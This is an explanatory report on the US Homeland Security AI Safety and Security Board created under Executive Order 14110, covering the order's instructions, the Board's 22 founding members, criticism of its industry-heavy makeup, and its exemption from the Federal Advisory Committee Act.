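# The Homeland Security AI Safety and Security Board: How Executive Order 14110 Created It

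## What did Section 4.3 of Executive Order 14110 tell Homeland Security to do?

The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board (the Board) advised the US Secretary of Homeland Security on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, meaning systems a country cannot do without, such as power grids, water systems, banks and hospitals. President Joe Biden ordered its creation on October 30, 2023. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced it on April 26, 2024, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) terminated it effective March 7, 2025.

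Biden's instruction is one clause of Executive Order 14110, which runs 36 pages in the Federal Register (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). An executive order is a written directive through which a President sets policy, usually by instructing federal agencies. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, describes the power to issue one as an accepted, inherent part of the presidency, although the Constitution does not mention it and no statute grants it in general terms. A valid order has the force of law, but a later President can revoke it. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes how George W. Bush revoked an order of Bill Clinton's in February 2001 and Barack Obama revoked Bush's replacement in January 2009. Donald Trump rescinded Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day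 he returned to office, as the national security law site Just Security reported.

Congress created DHS after the attacks of September 11, 2001, by putting 22 existing agencies under one Secretary. Its staff guard borders, screen air passengers, run disaster relief and process immigration applications. Mayorkas said the department had 260,000 employees in an April 2023 speech, which appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tackling an Evolving Threat Landscape* (2023). Within the department, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is mainly responsible for infrastructure and coordinates the national effort to protect critical infrastructure. Congress gave CISA its name and present duties in 2018.

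Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, lists the 16 sectors that the government recognises, including dams, chemicals, food and information technology. Each sector has at least one Sector Risk Management Agency, a federal body that works with the sector's owners and operators day to day and helps them manage risk. Nine departments and agencies fill this role, including the Treasury for financial services and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. Knowledge of the sectors is therefore spread across the government, and CISA's job is to identify risks that cross from one sector into another.

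### The five instructions

Section 4.3 has two parts. Subsection (a) covers protecting critical infrastructure from the risks of AI, and the last of its five instructions is to establish the Board. Subsection (b) covers using AI for cyber defence. It gave DHS and the Defense Department 180 days each to complete a trial of AI tools that find and fix flaws in government software.

| Clause | Who had to act | Task | Time limit | Calendar date |
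|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3(a)(i) | Sector Risk Management Agencies and regulators, with CISA | Assess AI risks in each sector and report to the Secretary of Homeland Security, then repeat at least yearly | 90 days | January 28, 2024 |
| 4.3(a)(ii) | Secretary of the Treasury | Publish best practices for financial institutions on AI-specific cybersecurity risks | 150 days | March 28, 2024 |
| 4.3(a)(iii) | Secretary of Homeland Security, with Commerce and others | Build federal AI risk guidance into safety guidelines for infrastructure operators | 180 days | April 27, 2024 |
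| 4.3(a)(iv) | National Security Adviser and budget director | Coordinate steps to make those guidelines mandatory | 240 days after completion of the guidelines | December 22, 2024, counting from April 26 |
| 4.3(a)(v) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Establish the Board | None | None |

The 90-day deadline for the first risk assessments, January 28, 2024, fell on a Sunday, and GAO gives the due date as Monday, January 29. All nine agencies submitted assessments, 17 in total: one for each sector and one for election infrastructure, which is a subsector. GAO checked them against six basic steps of risk assessment and found that none completed all six. Every assessment identified ways in which its sector used or might use AI, but only one estimated how likely any of the dangers was, and none combined likelihood with severity into a level of risk. The agencies blamed the 90-day limit, the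 novelty of the technology and a shortage of data. GAO also blamed DHS, which had not asked for likelihoods in its template. DHS agreed to fix its guidance, but GAO still listed that recommendation as open in February 2026, with an expected completion date of March 31, 2027.

The Treasury released its report a day before its deadline. Its staff interviewed 42 financial and technology companies and reported that large banks were pulling ahead of small ones because they had the data to build their own AI systems and train fraud detectors. *U.S. Department of the Treasury Releases Report on Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity* (2024) states that the report "does not impose any requirements."

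DHS's main product was a set of guidelines for the companies and public bodies that own and run infrastructure. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted DHS's Safety and Security Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* dates their adoption to April 26, 2024, one day before the deadline, and DHS (2024) published them on April 29. CISA led the work. The guidelines divide the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems that infrastructure depends on, and failures in how people design or deploy AI. An attacker might use AI to write messages that trick a plant's staff into giving up passwords, or tamper with the data used to train the plant's AI system.

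The advice follows the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in January 2023. ADMIN Magazine's *DHS Releases New Guidelines for Securing Critical Infrastructure* (2024) lists the framework's four parts. An operator builds an organisation that takes AI risk seriously ("govern"), works out where it uses AI and what could go wrong there ("map"), finds repeatable ways to test and track the risks ("measure"), and acts on them in order of importance ("manage"). CISA drew on the January assessments and existing federal policy, which gave it more than 150 beneficial uses of AI but almost no estimates of how likely any given failure was.

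Because operators could ignore the guidelines, clause (iv) told the President's National Security Adviser and the director of the Office of Management and Budget to coordinate the agencies with authority over infrastructure as they took steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof, through regulatory or other appropriate action". This is the only clause in subsection 4.3(a) that aimed to turn advice into binding rules, and it gave the Board no role. The two officials had to consult the Secretary of Homeland Security, so Mayorkas could have passed on the Board's views, but agencies with their own regulatory powers would have had to make the rules.

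Clause (iv) did not bind independent regulatory agencies such as the Federal Communications Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Reserve, because the order's definition of "agency" leaves them out. Biden only "encouraged" these agencies, which oversee much of telecommunications, nuclear power and banking, to consider mandates.

The 240 days ran from the completion of the guidelines, so the deadline fell in the last days of December 2024, about four weeks before Trump revoked the order. (The U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed the deadline as June 26, 2024, apparently counting from the date of the order.) An executive order Trump issued in June 2026 gives DHS and CISA new AI security tasks, but according to the law firm Alston & Bird, it favours voluntary measures and disclaims any authority to license AI models.

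### The Board's clause, phrase by phrase

The first sentence of clause (v) says the Secretary "shall" establish the Board "as an advisory committee pursuant to section 871 of the Homeland Security Act". Mayorkas therefore had to create the Board, though he could decide how to set it up. As an advisory committee, it could make recommendations, but nobody had to follow them. Section 871 lets the Secretary create such committees and exempt them from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), the 1972 law on openness and balance in groups that advise the executive branch. Clause (v) does not mention FACA, but its reference to section 871 allowed Mayorkas to exempt the Board without requiring him to. He did so, according to the Federal Register (2024) notice of the Board's creation.

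The second sentence first requires the Board to include "AI experts from the private sector, academia, and government, as appropriate". It leaves out civil society, which Biden had named alongside those three groups when he called for a joint effort in the order's opening section. It also reserves no seats for people who run power plants or railways, though they could qualify as AI experts. But "include" sets only a minimum, and "as appropriate" loosens even that, so Mayorkas had wide freedom to add other kinds of members.

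The Board was to advise the Secretary and "the Federal Government's critical infrastructure community", a phrase missing from the order's list of definitions. It most naturally means CISA, the Sector Risk Management Agencies and the regulators. It does not obviously include private operators, though they would have to act on much of the advice. By April 2024, DHS was describing a wider audience that included private companies and the general public.

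Under the clause, the Board's advice was meant to strengthen "security, resilience, and incident response related to AI usage in critical infrastructure". Security, in ordinary use, means keeping attackers out and preventing harmful failures. Resilience is a system's ability to keep working, or recover quickly, when something fails anyway. Incident response is what people do during and after the failure, such as detecting it, shutting systems down, and notifying others. Because all three are limited to AI usage in critical infrastructure, the clause doesn't cover DHS's own use of AI at the border, or the safety of advanced AI models in general except where it affects infrastructure.

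The instruction to create the Board is the only one of the five without a deadline; the law firm Brownstein's chart of the order's deadlines lists it as "Unspecified." The clause names no chair and sets no number of members, budget, meeting schedule or term of office. It requires no written report and does not oblige any official to publish or reply to one. It also leaves open whether FACA's rules apply. Mayorkas had to settle all these points himself, so the later announcement, notice and charter did more to define the Board than the order did.

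### How the department presented the task

On the day Biden signed the order, Mayorkas began to fill in details it had left out. WTTL's *Governments Seek to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* reprints his statement, in which he called the new body the "AI Safety and Security Advisory Board", adding "Advisory" to the name used in the order. He said he looked forward to chairing the Board, which would mean leading the committee that was to advise him. He also described its purpose more broadly than Biden had, saying it would "help guide the responsible development and safe deployment of AI", without mentioning infrastructure in that sentence. A DHS fact sheet quoted in FEDagent's *DHS Poised to Play Key Role Under Artificial Intelligence Order* also used the longer name, but placed the Board under the heading of critical infrastructure and cyberspace.

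DHS was already working on AI before the order. In April 2023 Mayorkas set up an internal AI Task Force to find uses for AI in the department's work, such as screening cargo, spotting goods made with forced labour and detecting fentanyl shipments. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, its areas of study also included the effect of AI on critical infrastructure. Also in April, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had asked the Homeland Security Advisory Council, an existing group of outside advisers, to study AI. In September DHS (2023) announced policies on AI and face recognition and named its first Chief AI Officer.

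Some in Congress already thought there were too many such efforts. In a May 2023 letter, Nancy Mace, who chaired a House subcommittee on technology, complained to Mayorkas that the Task Force would further complicate an "already fragmented approach" to AI across the government (House Oversight Committee, 2023). She also wanted it to work on border security. Her complaint about fragmentation applies at least as well to the Board, which gave DHS another source of advice on AI while the Task Force was still at work.

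### The case against giving DHS this role

Two days after the signing, Tech Policy Press and Just Security jointly published *White House Executive Order on AI Gives Sweeping Mandate to DHS* (Hendrix, 2023). Hendrix observed that DHS had perhaps the longest to-do list of any department under the order. Besides infrastructure, the list covered AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, theft of intellectual property and visas for AI experts. Hendrix doubted that DHS had earned the job, citing a DHS app whose facial recognition had reportedly failed for Black users and long-standing concerns about the department's surveillance. He suggested that DHS might have to improve its own record before it could reliably lead others.

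Much of his evidence came from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Just Security's *DHS Must Evaluate and Overhaul its Flawed Automated Systems* sets out the centre's case, which focuses on the Automated Targeting System. Customs and Border Protection, a DHS agency, uses this database to decide which travellers to scrutinise further. The system compares airline, border and motor vehicle records with watch lists and with rules about suspicious behaviour. The Brennan Center's researchers argued that DHS had published almost nothing useful about how the system makes predictions and, after two decades, still no empirical test of whether it works. They also objected to the system's use of social media data, which the government had repeatedly found of little or no value for screening, and of watch lists that heavily affect Muslims.

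DHS replied, if at all, with promises. Mayorkas had said in April 2023 that the department would test its AI rigorously to avoid bias and make sure it could be explained to the public. In his statement on the order, he committed DHS to protecting privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and the fact sheet repeated the pledge.

The criticism of DHS's own systems is strong, but it does not settle whether DHS was the wrong department to host the Board. CISA, which had the relevant expertise, does different work from Customs and Border Protection, and no other agency had a comparable view across all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The criticism is a stronger argument against the department's credibility, since Mayorkas was responsible for both agencies and meant to chair the Board himself. The clause creating the Board did not offer a remedy, because it did not cover the department's traveller-screening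 systems.

DHS only partly kept its promises. According to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025), the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, credited it in early 2025 with progress, including the Chief AI Officer and an inventory of its AI uses, but identified 20 areas for improvement. Biometric Update reported from the same audit that the department's civil rights office still had no formal process for continuing oversight of AI, and that its framework for assessing AI's risks to civil rights was still a draft.

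## What did Mayorkas announce on April 26, 2024, and whom did he appoint?

Mayorkas announced the Board on Friday, April 26, 2024, in a press release and a call with reporters, and named its first 22 members. Biden had signed the order 179 days earlier. The Board had no deadline, but the infrastructure guidelines were due the next day, and the department seems to have wanted to present the two together. When DHS published the guidelines the following Monday, it mentioned the new Board at the top of the press release for them.

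SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) reprints the April 26 press release, in which DHS gave the Board two initial tasks. Members would write "actionable recommendations" for adopting AI safely in essential services and create a forum where DHS, infrastructure operators and AI companies could share information about security risks. DHS hoped to help transport companies, pipeline and power grid operators, and internet service providers, among others. The Board would first meet in early May and then every quarter.

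To explain the urgency, DHS quoted two warnings from its Homeland Threat Assessment for 2024, a public report on dangers to the country. The department had issued the report in September 2023, before the executive order, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS establishes AI Safety and Security Board*. The first warning was that AI tools could make cyber attacks on targets such as pipelines and railways larger, faster and harder to detect. The second was that China and other states were developing AI that could undermine American cyber defences, including generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) to support malware attacks.

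Both warnings concern enemies who attack with AI, but the order's clause on the Board was about AI that infrastructure operators use themselves. Mayorkas himself warned about this use, telling the Wall Street Journal that a failure to deploy AI safely in critical infrastructure "can be devastating", as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang, and more join the federal AI safety board*. He also saw benefits, such as faster diagnosis of illness and early detection of faults in power plants.

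Mayorkas offered few specifics about what DHS was already doing, and The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder* describes him as "tightlipped". When a reporter asked about the AI-generated phone calls that had imitated Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary in January, Mayorkas replied that this was why the country needed the Board. His answer described the Board's task too broadly. Election systems count as critical infrastructure, but that category covers such things as voting machines and voter rolls, which the calls did not attack.

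The members' statements in the release also ranged widely. Ed Bastian of Delta Air Lines talked about AI that schedules crews and predicts turbulence, which works very differently from the chatbots that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Creative Collaboration's *Critics question tech-heavy lineup of new Homeland Security AI safety board* (2024) took this as a sign that the members might not agree on what they were protecting people from. The order's definition of AI covers both, because it includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people set. The Board's subject was therefore clear enough in law but very broad for a group that planned to meet four times a year.

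### The 22 founding members

| Group | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI and technology companies | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (NVIDIA), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Shantanu Narayen (Adobe), Sundar Pichai (Alphabet), Chuck Robbins (Cisco), Adam Selipsky (Amazon Web Services), Lisa Su (AMD) | 10 |
| Infrastructure and defence companies | Ed Bastian (Delta Air Lines), Vicki Hollub (Occidental Petroleum), Kathy Warden (Northrop Grumman) | 3 |
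| Civil rights and policy groups | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Damon Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) | 5 |
| Academia | Fei-Fei Li (Stanford University) | 1 |
| Government | Bruce Harrell (Mayor of Seattle), Wes Moore (Governor of Maryland), Arati Prabhakar (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy) | 3 |

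All 13 company members were chief executives, and they made up 59 percent of the Board. This supports the Associated Press's remark, in SecurityWeek's *Tech CEOs Altman, Nadella, Pichai and Others Join Government AI Safety Board*, that "corporate executives dominate". The ten technology executives alone fell just short of a majority.

Some members could be grouped differently. Quartz counted Chowdhury among the technology members and Turner Lee among the academics, for totals of 11 and two. But Chowdhury's Humane Intelligence is a non-profit that reviews companies' AI products for safety and ethics, so she does not add to the 13 company seats. Li, the only member from a university, was previously chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud.

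The Board had few members who ran infrastructure outside information technology. That is one of the 16 sectors, so the technology companies could claim seats as operators as well as AI developers, but the only other companies with seats were an airline, an oil company and a defence contractor. None of the 13 companies was a bank, a hospital group, an electric utility or a telephone company. Yet Mayorkas had named utilities, financial services and food among the services the Board would help protect, according to *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board* (Shepardson, 2024). Harrell came closest to filling the gap, because Seattle owns its electricity and water utilities. Mayorkas could have added operators later, since the Board's terms allowed up to 35 members.

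### How Mayorkas defended his choices

Mayorkas said he was personally involved in choosing the members. Asked about criticism of Altman, he said he had "no hesitation" about appointing him, according to FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure*. He praised Moore and Harrell as "ahead of the curve" in thinking about AI's potential and risks for government.

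Mayorkas argued that the Board should produce "practical solutions" rather than theory, and so needed the "key developers" of the technology. This is reasonable up to a point, since a railway that wants to put an AI system in its control room needs to know how the system tends to fail, and the system's developer has usually tested it more than anyone else. Goldman (2024), in *Big Tech is pouring hundreds of billions into AI*, accepted that a board on AI in infrastructure needed input from companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but questioned how much say they should have over what counts as safe.

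Mayorkas deliberately left out social media companies. He called their work "a discrete line of endeavor" that he did not see as central to the Board's focus. FedScoop pointed out that social media is not one of the 16 sectors, which supports him. But the exclusion is harder to reconcile with his answer about the fake Biden calls, or with Wiley's statement in the press release, which included "bias and hate speech online" among the dangers.

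The explanation also fits some of the missing companies better than others. It covers X, Elon Musk's social network, and Meta as the owner of Facebook and Instagram. But Meta was also a leading AI developer, with its Llama family of models, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained on X, "We were snubbed." The explanation doesn't cover two of Musk's other companies, xAI and SpaceX. xAI was separate from X at the time and had its own AI model, Grok. SpaceX, his rocket company, sells internet access through its Starlink satellites, and DHS had named internet service providers among the businesses the Board would help.

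Two years later, Donald Trump made nearly the opposite choice for a White House technology council. *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) reported that he appointed Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, but neither Altman nor Musk. Huang had a seat on both bodies.

### The missing open-weight developers

Meta's absence mattered most to supporters of open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. Many critics called them "open source", although their licences vary in how much they allow. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers pay to use it. Besides Meta, Goldman noted the absence of xAI, which had released Grok-1 under an open-source licence, and of Hugging Face and Databricks, which promote open models.

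Joseph Thacker, an AI engineer at the security company AppOmni, thought this created a large conflict of interest. He told ITPro, in *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*, that companies selling closed models have an incentive to recommend against open ones "for 'safety reasons'" because it would help their sales. He still expected the Board to teach people how AI systems work, and hoped it would write a practical AI security standard for companies to follow.

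The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, went much further in a Wall Street Journal op-ed. It complained that none of the 22 members represented a startup and that only two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were privately held. It argued that every new rule costs money to follow, which a giant company can afford but a startup or a group of volunteers often cannot. Large AI companies, it said, could therefore call for regulation in the name of safety and use it to get rid of competitors. As a precedent, it cited Microsoft's leaders, who had once questioned the security of Linux, the free operating system.

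The op-ed's point about startups is correct, though Andreessen Horowitz invests in them and so had its own money at stake. The op-ed is also careless in places. It puts the value of the smallest organisation on the Board at around $1 billion, which only makes sense if one ignores the non-profits.

The underlying disagreement is over whether open-weight models are more dangerous than closed ones. The op-ed quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who warned that a developer has "no real recourse" to pull back an open model once bad actors have it. It counters with work from Stanford and the research institute RAND, which it describes as finding that open models pose no greater risk than closed ones. Hassabis's point about recall is true, but it also favours companies that sell closed models. Thacker worried that a board without Meta or Hugging Face would hear that point without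 hearing the opposing argument.

The Stack similarly concluded that one of the most prominent providers of open models would have no chance to argue for them. Krishna and Pichai could still have argued for open-weight development. Krishna's company, IBM, had joined Meta in December 2023 to found the AI Alliance, which promotes open AI. Pichai's company, Google, had released the weights of its Gemma models in February 2024, though it also had closed models to sell.

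### Companies advising on their own products

Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, made the broader objection in a much-quoted post: "Foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement." She objected particularly to OpenAI's seat. Engadget's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and other tech leaders* likewise asked whether people who promote AI for a living could give advice that did not mainly serve their own companies. The Stack found it hard to imagine that companies with billions invested in AI would recommend serious limits on its use, especially when infrastructure operators had so much to spend on it. It also regretted the absence of independent critics who might have pushed for limits, including Gebru and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face.

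These critics expected the Board to be too lenient, while Andreessen Horowitz expected it to favour burdensome rules. The two fears are compatible, because a company might resist limits on what it sells and still welcome rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

Mayorkas answered critics in the Wall Street Journal by saying that the executives "understand the mission of this board" and that the mission was not "about business development". He was expressing trust in his appointees but offered no safeguard. The civil rights seats were a more concrete answer, because Wiley, Hewitt and Reeve Givens all led organisations that press for civil rights or civil liberties and had no AI products to sell. The day after the Board's first meeting, Mayorkas said the discussion had shown that the civil rights implications of AI were "part and parcel of safety", according to GovCIO Media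 & Research's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as 'Part and Parcel'*. But the Board had only five members from civil rights and policy groups, compared with 13 from companies. DHS was also hiring 50 AI experts, who The Stack hoped would act as a counterweight.

The best reply to Gebru is that the Board could not make rules. DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) describes its duties as "solely advisory". They mainly concerned how operators use AI rather than how OpenAI or Google should build it. The Board also could not have shaped the April guidelines, because DHS published them before the members had met.

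That reply is incomplete, because advice can affect which companies make money even if it binds no one. If the Board had told electric utilities to avoid open-weight models, for example, sellers of closed models would have gained customers without any new regulation. Only the members' discussions and recommendations could show whether they tried to steer the advice this way. The membership list does show that companies held a majority, that startups had no seat and that several large sectors had no company representing them.

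The notice asks for varied expertise and a cross-section of people with an interest in DHS's work, but it sets no quota for any group and no limit on company seats. There is therefore no fixed standard for judging whether Mayorkas kept his department's promise of a "balanced membership". Members sat as representatives of outside organisations, so DHS expected executives to speak for their companies, and Mayorkas decided how many members from outside industry were enough.

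## Why was the Board exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act?

The Board was exempt because Mayorkas chose to exempt it. Congress had given him that power, and Biden's order left the decision to him. In the notice announcing the Board's creation, DHS cited "the sensitive nature of the subject matter involved" as the reason.

Congress passed FACA in 1972, when many of its members were concerned about the groups advising the executive branch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2010), critics believed that the committees duplicated one another's work and lacked proper oversight. Some citizens also doubted that the committees served the public interest, partly because many of them met in private. Congress still considered outside advice useful, but it wanted fewer committees and wanted the public to know who sat on them, what they did and what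 they cost.

The U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) currently bars a committee advising a department from meeting until its charter is on file with the department's head and with the House and Senate committees that oversee the department. The charter sets out the committee's purpose, duties, expected cost and likely number of meetings. The membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". Whoever sets up the committee must also guard against improper influence by the official who appoints the members or by "any special interest".

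A committee covered by the Act must announce each meeting in the Federal Register and let the public attend and submit statements. A federal official has to chair or attend every meeting, approve the agenda in advance, and end the meeting if the public interest calls for it. The committee must keep detailed minutes, which its chair certifies as accurate. Anyone may inspect those minutes, along with drafts and working papers, unless an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) protects them.

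FACA also lets the head of a department close any part of a meeting on grounds listed in another law, including protecting classified information and companies' confidential business information. The department head must give the reasons in writing, and the committee must then publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. Mayorkas could therefore have kept the Board under FACA and closed the sensitive parts of its meetings.

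### How section 871 works

Section 871(a) of the Homeland Security Act, in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, lets the Secretary create any advisory committee he or she thinks necessary, appoint its members, and exempt it from FACA. If the Secretary exempts a committee, he or she must announce it in a Federal Register notice "identifying its purpose and membership".

Section 871 sets no test for exempting a committee from FACA. Mayorkas did not have to show that the Board's subject was sensitive, or that closed sessions under FACA would have protected it inadequately. He gave a reason even though section 871 did not require one, but it was too brief to explain which subjects were sensitive or why the Board needed an exemption from all of FACA.

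Biden's reference to section 871 did not commit Mayorkas to exempting the Board, since DHS also cites section 871(a) for committees that follow FACA. DHS's *Notice of the Renewal of the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee Charter* (2023) shows that the CISA committee is one of them. However, Congress had ordered DHS to create that committee, which it had not done for the Board.

An exemption can be narrower than the Board's. In January 2024, the U.S. Secret Service (2024), which is part of DHS, announced that its Cyber Investigations Advisory Board was exempt from FACA's "public notice, reporting, and open meeting requirements" because members would discuss matters sensitive to law enforcement. That reason was more specific than the one given for the AI board, which Mayorkas exempted from the entire Act three months later.

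### A notice without names

The Board's notice states the Board's purpose, which clearly meets one half of the publication condition. Whether it meets the other half, on membership, is harder to judge, because the "Membership" section lists rules about size, terms and expertise but names no members. The names appeared in the press release, which the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024) reprinted.

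Whether this was enough depends on the meaning of "identifying its ... membership," which section 871 does not define. In ordinary English, identifying a committee's membership means saying who is on it. That reading also fits the condition's purpose, since the notice is the only publicity section 871 requires in return for an exemption. DHS already had the names, since the Office of the Federal Register logged the notice at 8:45 a.m. on April 26, the day of the announcement.

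DHS could answer that the condition concerns the founding of a committee, which may happen before anyone has agreed to serve, and that rules of composition stay accurate when members leave. It could also point out that its *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022), for another exempt body, names no individuals either. But that notice lists six departments and agencies that would each have a seat, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, so readers learned more from it about the board's membership.

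The statute can be read either way. If the stricter reading is right, DHS missed a condition of the exemption, though it could presumably have fixed this with a second notice. The practical harm was small at first because the press release was public. But a press release is a weaker guarantee than a legal duty to publish, and DHS could have added members later without naming them in the Federal Register.

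### Why the members were not government employees

People from outside government can sit on a federal committee as special Government employees or as representatives. Special Government employees are temporary or part-time federal employees appointed for their own judgement, while representatives speak for an outside organisation or interest and do not become government employees. DHS admitted only representatives to the Board and expressly ruled out special Government employees.

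The notice does not explain this choice, but it fits the people Mayorkas wanted. He had picked most of them because of the organisations they led, and heads of technology companies often own large stakes in them. A federal criminal law, section 208 of title 18, bars government employees from working on particular official matters in which they or their outside employers have a financial interest. It covers special Government employees but not representatives.

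If the Board had discussed which AI chips electric utilities should buy, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA could have taken part freely as a representative, whereas a special Government employee in his position might have had to leave the room or get permission to stay.

Executives could still have served under the stricter status. Under section 208, the official who appoints a special Government employee to an advisory committee can certify in writing that the need for that person's services outweighs the possible conflict of interest. Congress added a sentence to section 871(a) that allows members of exempt committees to receive such certifications too. The ban also applies only to "particular" matters, such as a contract or a rule aimed at one industry, so members could still have discussed broad policy.

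DHS had taken a stricter approach with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyber incidents. Its members from outside government, some of whom came from cybersecurity and software companies, served as special Government employees. DHS also warned them that they might have to sign non-disclosure agreements or obtain security clearances, neither of which the AI board's notice mentions.

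There is a reasonable case for representatives. Everyone at the table knows that the head of a company speaks for the company and can discount the advice accordingly. The public, however, can discount advice only if it can see who gave it. A recommendation from the Board as a whole would not have shown which members had pushed for it, and the exemption from FACA meant that nobody outside could watch them do so. (Arati Prabhakar was a special case. As a full-time White House official, she was subject to federal ethics law whatever her status on the Board.)

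### What the public could still obtain

The exemption meant that the Board did not have to file a charter with Congress, balance its membership, announce its meetings and open them to the public, keep minutes or make its papers available. It also spared the Board a yearly review by the General Services Administration, which oversees advisory committees, of whether it should continue. Being exempt from the rule requiring a federal official at meetings made little difference, because Mayorkas chaired the Board and would have satisfied it anyway. DHS promised a balanced membership in the notice as its own policy, since the Act's requirement did not apply.

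Section 871 does not let the Secretary waive FOIA, the law under which anyone can request records from a federal agency. People could therefore still request agendas, emails and papers about the Board from DHS's files. DHS could withhold some of this material, such as confidential business information. FOIA also exempts memos within or between agencies, but that exemption fits a note between DHS officials better than a letter from a chief executive who sat on the Board to represent a company.

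A court case about an earlier AI body shows how much less FOIA offers the public than FACA does. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the President. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit research group, sued the commission in September 2019. EPIC complained that the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings without publishing a notice, an agenda or minutes. A commentator quoted in Lawfare wrote that outsiders knew only that "appointed people met to discuss these very topics".

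In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled first on FOIA. He held that the commission had to answer requests itself because Congress had called it an "establishment in the executive branch", a phrase that FOIA uses in its definition of an agency. Biden and Mayorkas used no such phrase for the AI board, which sat within DHS and could only advise, so it was probably not an agency in its own right. FOIA would therefore have covered papers held by DHS, but probably not those kept only in members' own offices.

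In his second opinion, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), McFadden held that the commission had to obey FACA as well. The government had argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. It had also argued that the commission fell outside FACA because its members were permanent part-time federal employees, and the act does not cover a committee made up entirely of permanent staff. McFadden rejected both arguments. The members were not permanent, because they had jobs elsewhere, met irregularly and would serve only for the life of a temporary body. Congress had also exempted another commission from FACA in the same law, so it knew how to grant an exemption and had not given this commission one.

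McFadden compared the two laws to the Roman god Janus, with FOIA looking back and FACA looking forward. FOIA covers only records that already exist, and only once someone asks for them. FACA requires a committee to announce its meetings and publish its papers without waiting for a request. The difference matters most for minutes, because FOIA does not require anyone to write them. If the Board's staff took none, there would be nothing to request.

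EPIC's victory led the commission to schedule its first public plenary meeting for July 20, 2020, seven weeks after the ruling (EPIC, 2020). The parties settled the rest of the case a year later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

The same suit against the Board would almost certainly have failed. EPIC won because nobody had exempted the commission, whereas Mayorkas had exempted the Board under a power that Congress gave him. A challenger could have attacked the notice for its missing names, but would have had little time, because EPIC needed about eight months to get its FACA ruling and the Board lasted little more than ten.

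### How other advisory bodies handled secrecy

| Body | Subject | FACA |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Major cyber incidents | Exempt |
| Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council | Talks between companies and agencies on protecting infrastructure | Exempt |
| Secret Service Cyber Investigations Advisory Board | Investigating cybercrime | Exempt from notice, reporting and open-meeting rules |
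| CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee | Cybersecurity advice for CISA | Applies |
| National Infrastructure Advisory Council | Security of critical infrastructure | Applies |
| President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee | Security of communications networks | Applies |
| National AI Advisory Committee | Federal AI policy | Applies |
| National Security Commission on AI | AI and national defence | Applied, after EPIC's lawsuit |

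Exemptions were therefore common at DHS, especially where companies might discuss their own weaknesses. The clearest example is the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which was used mainly to let competitors and officials discuss threats in private. In a list of DHS advisory committees attached to a January 2025 letter, Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, traced that council and ten others to section 871.

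But the table also includes three committees that advised on the security of infrastructure or networks under FACA. In an order reprinted in the U.S. Code, Biden extended the infrastructure and telecommunications committees in September 2023, a month before he ordered the Board's creation. DHS was responsible for both, and both relied on senior executives from industry. It is therefore hard to argue that executives need an exemption from FACA to advise on protecting infrastructure. The National AI Advisory Committee advised the President under FACA, so the subject of AI did not require an exemption either.

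### Candour against scrutiny

There are good reasons to hold some discussions in private. A pipeline company that has found a way to make its leak detector give false readings should be able to warn others without telling attackers. Its executives may also stay silent if competitors, journalists and lawyers are listening.

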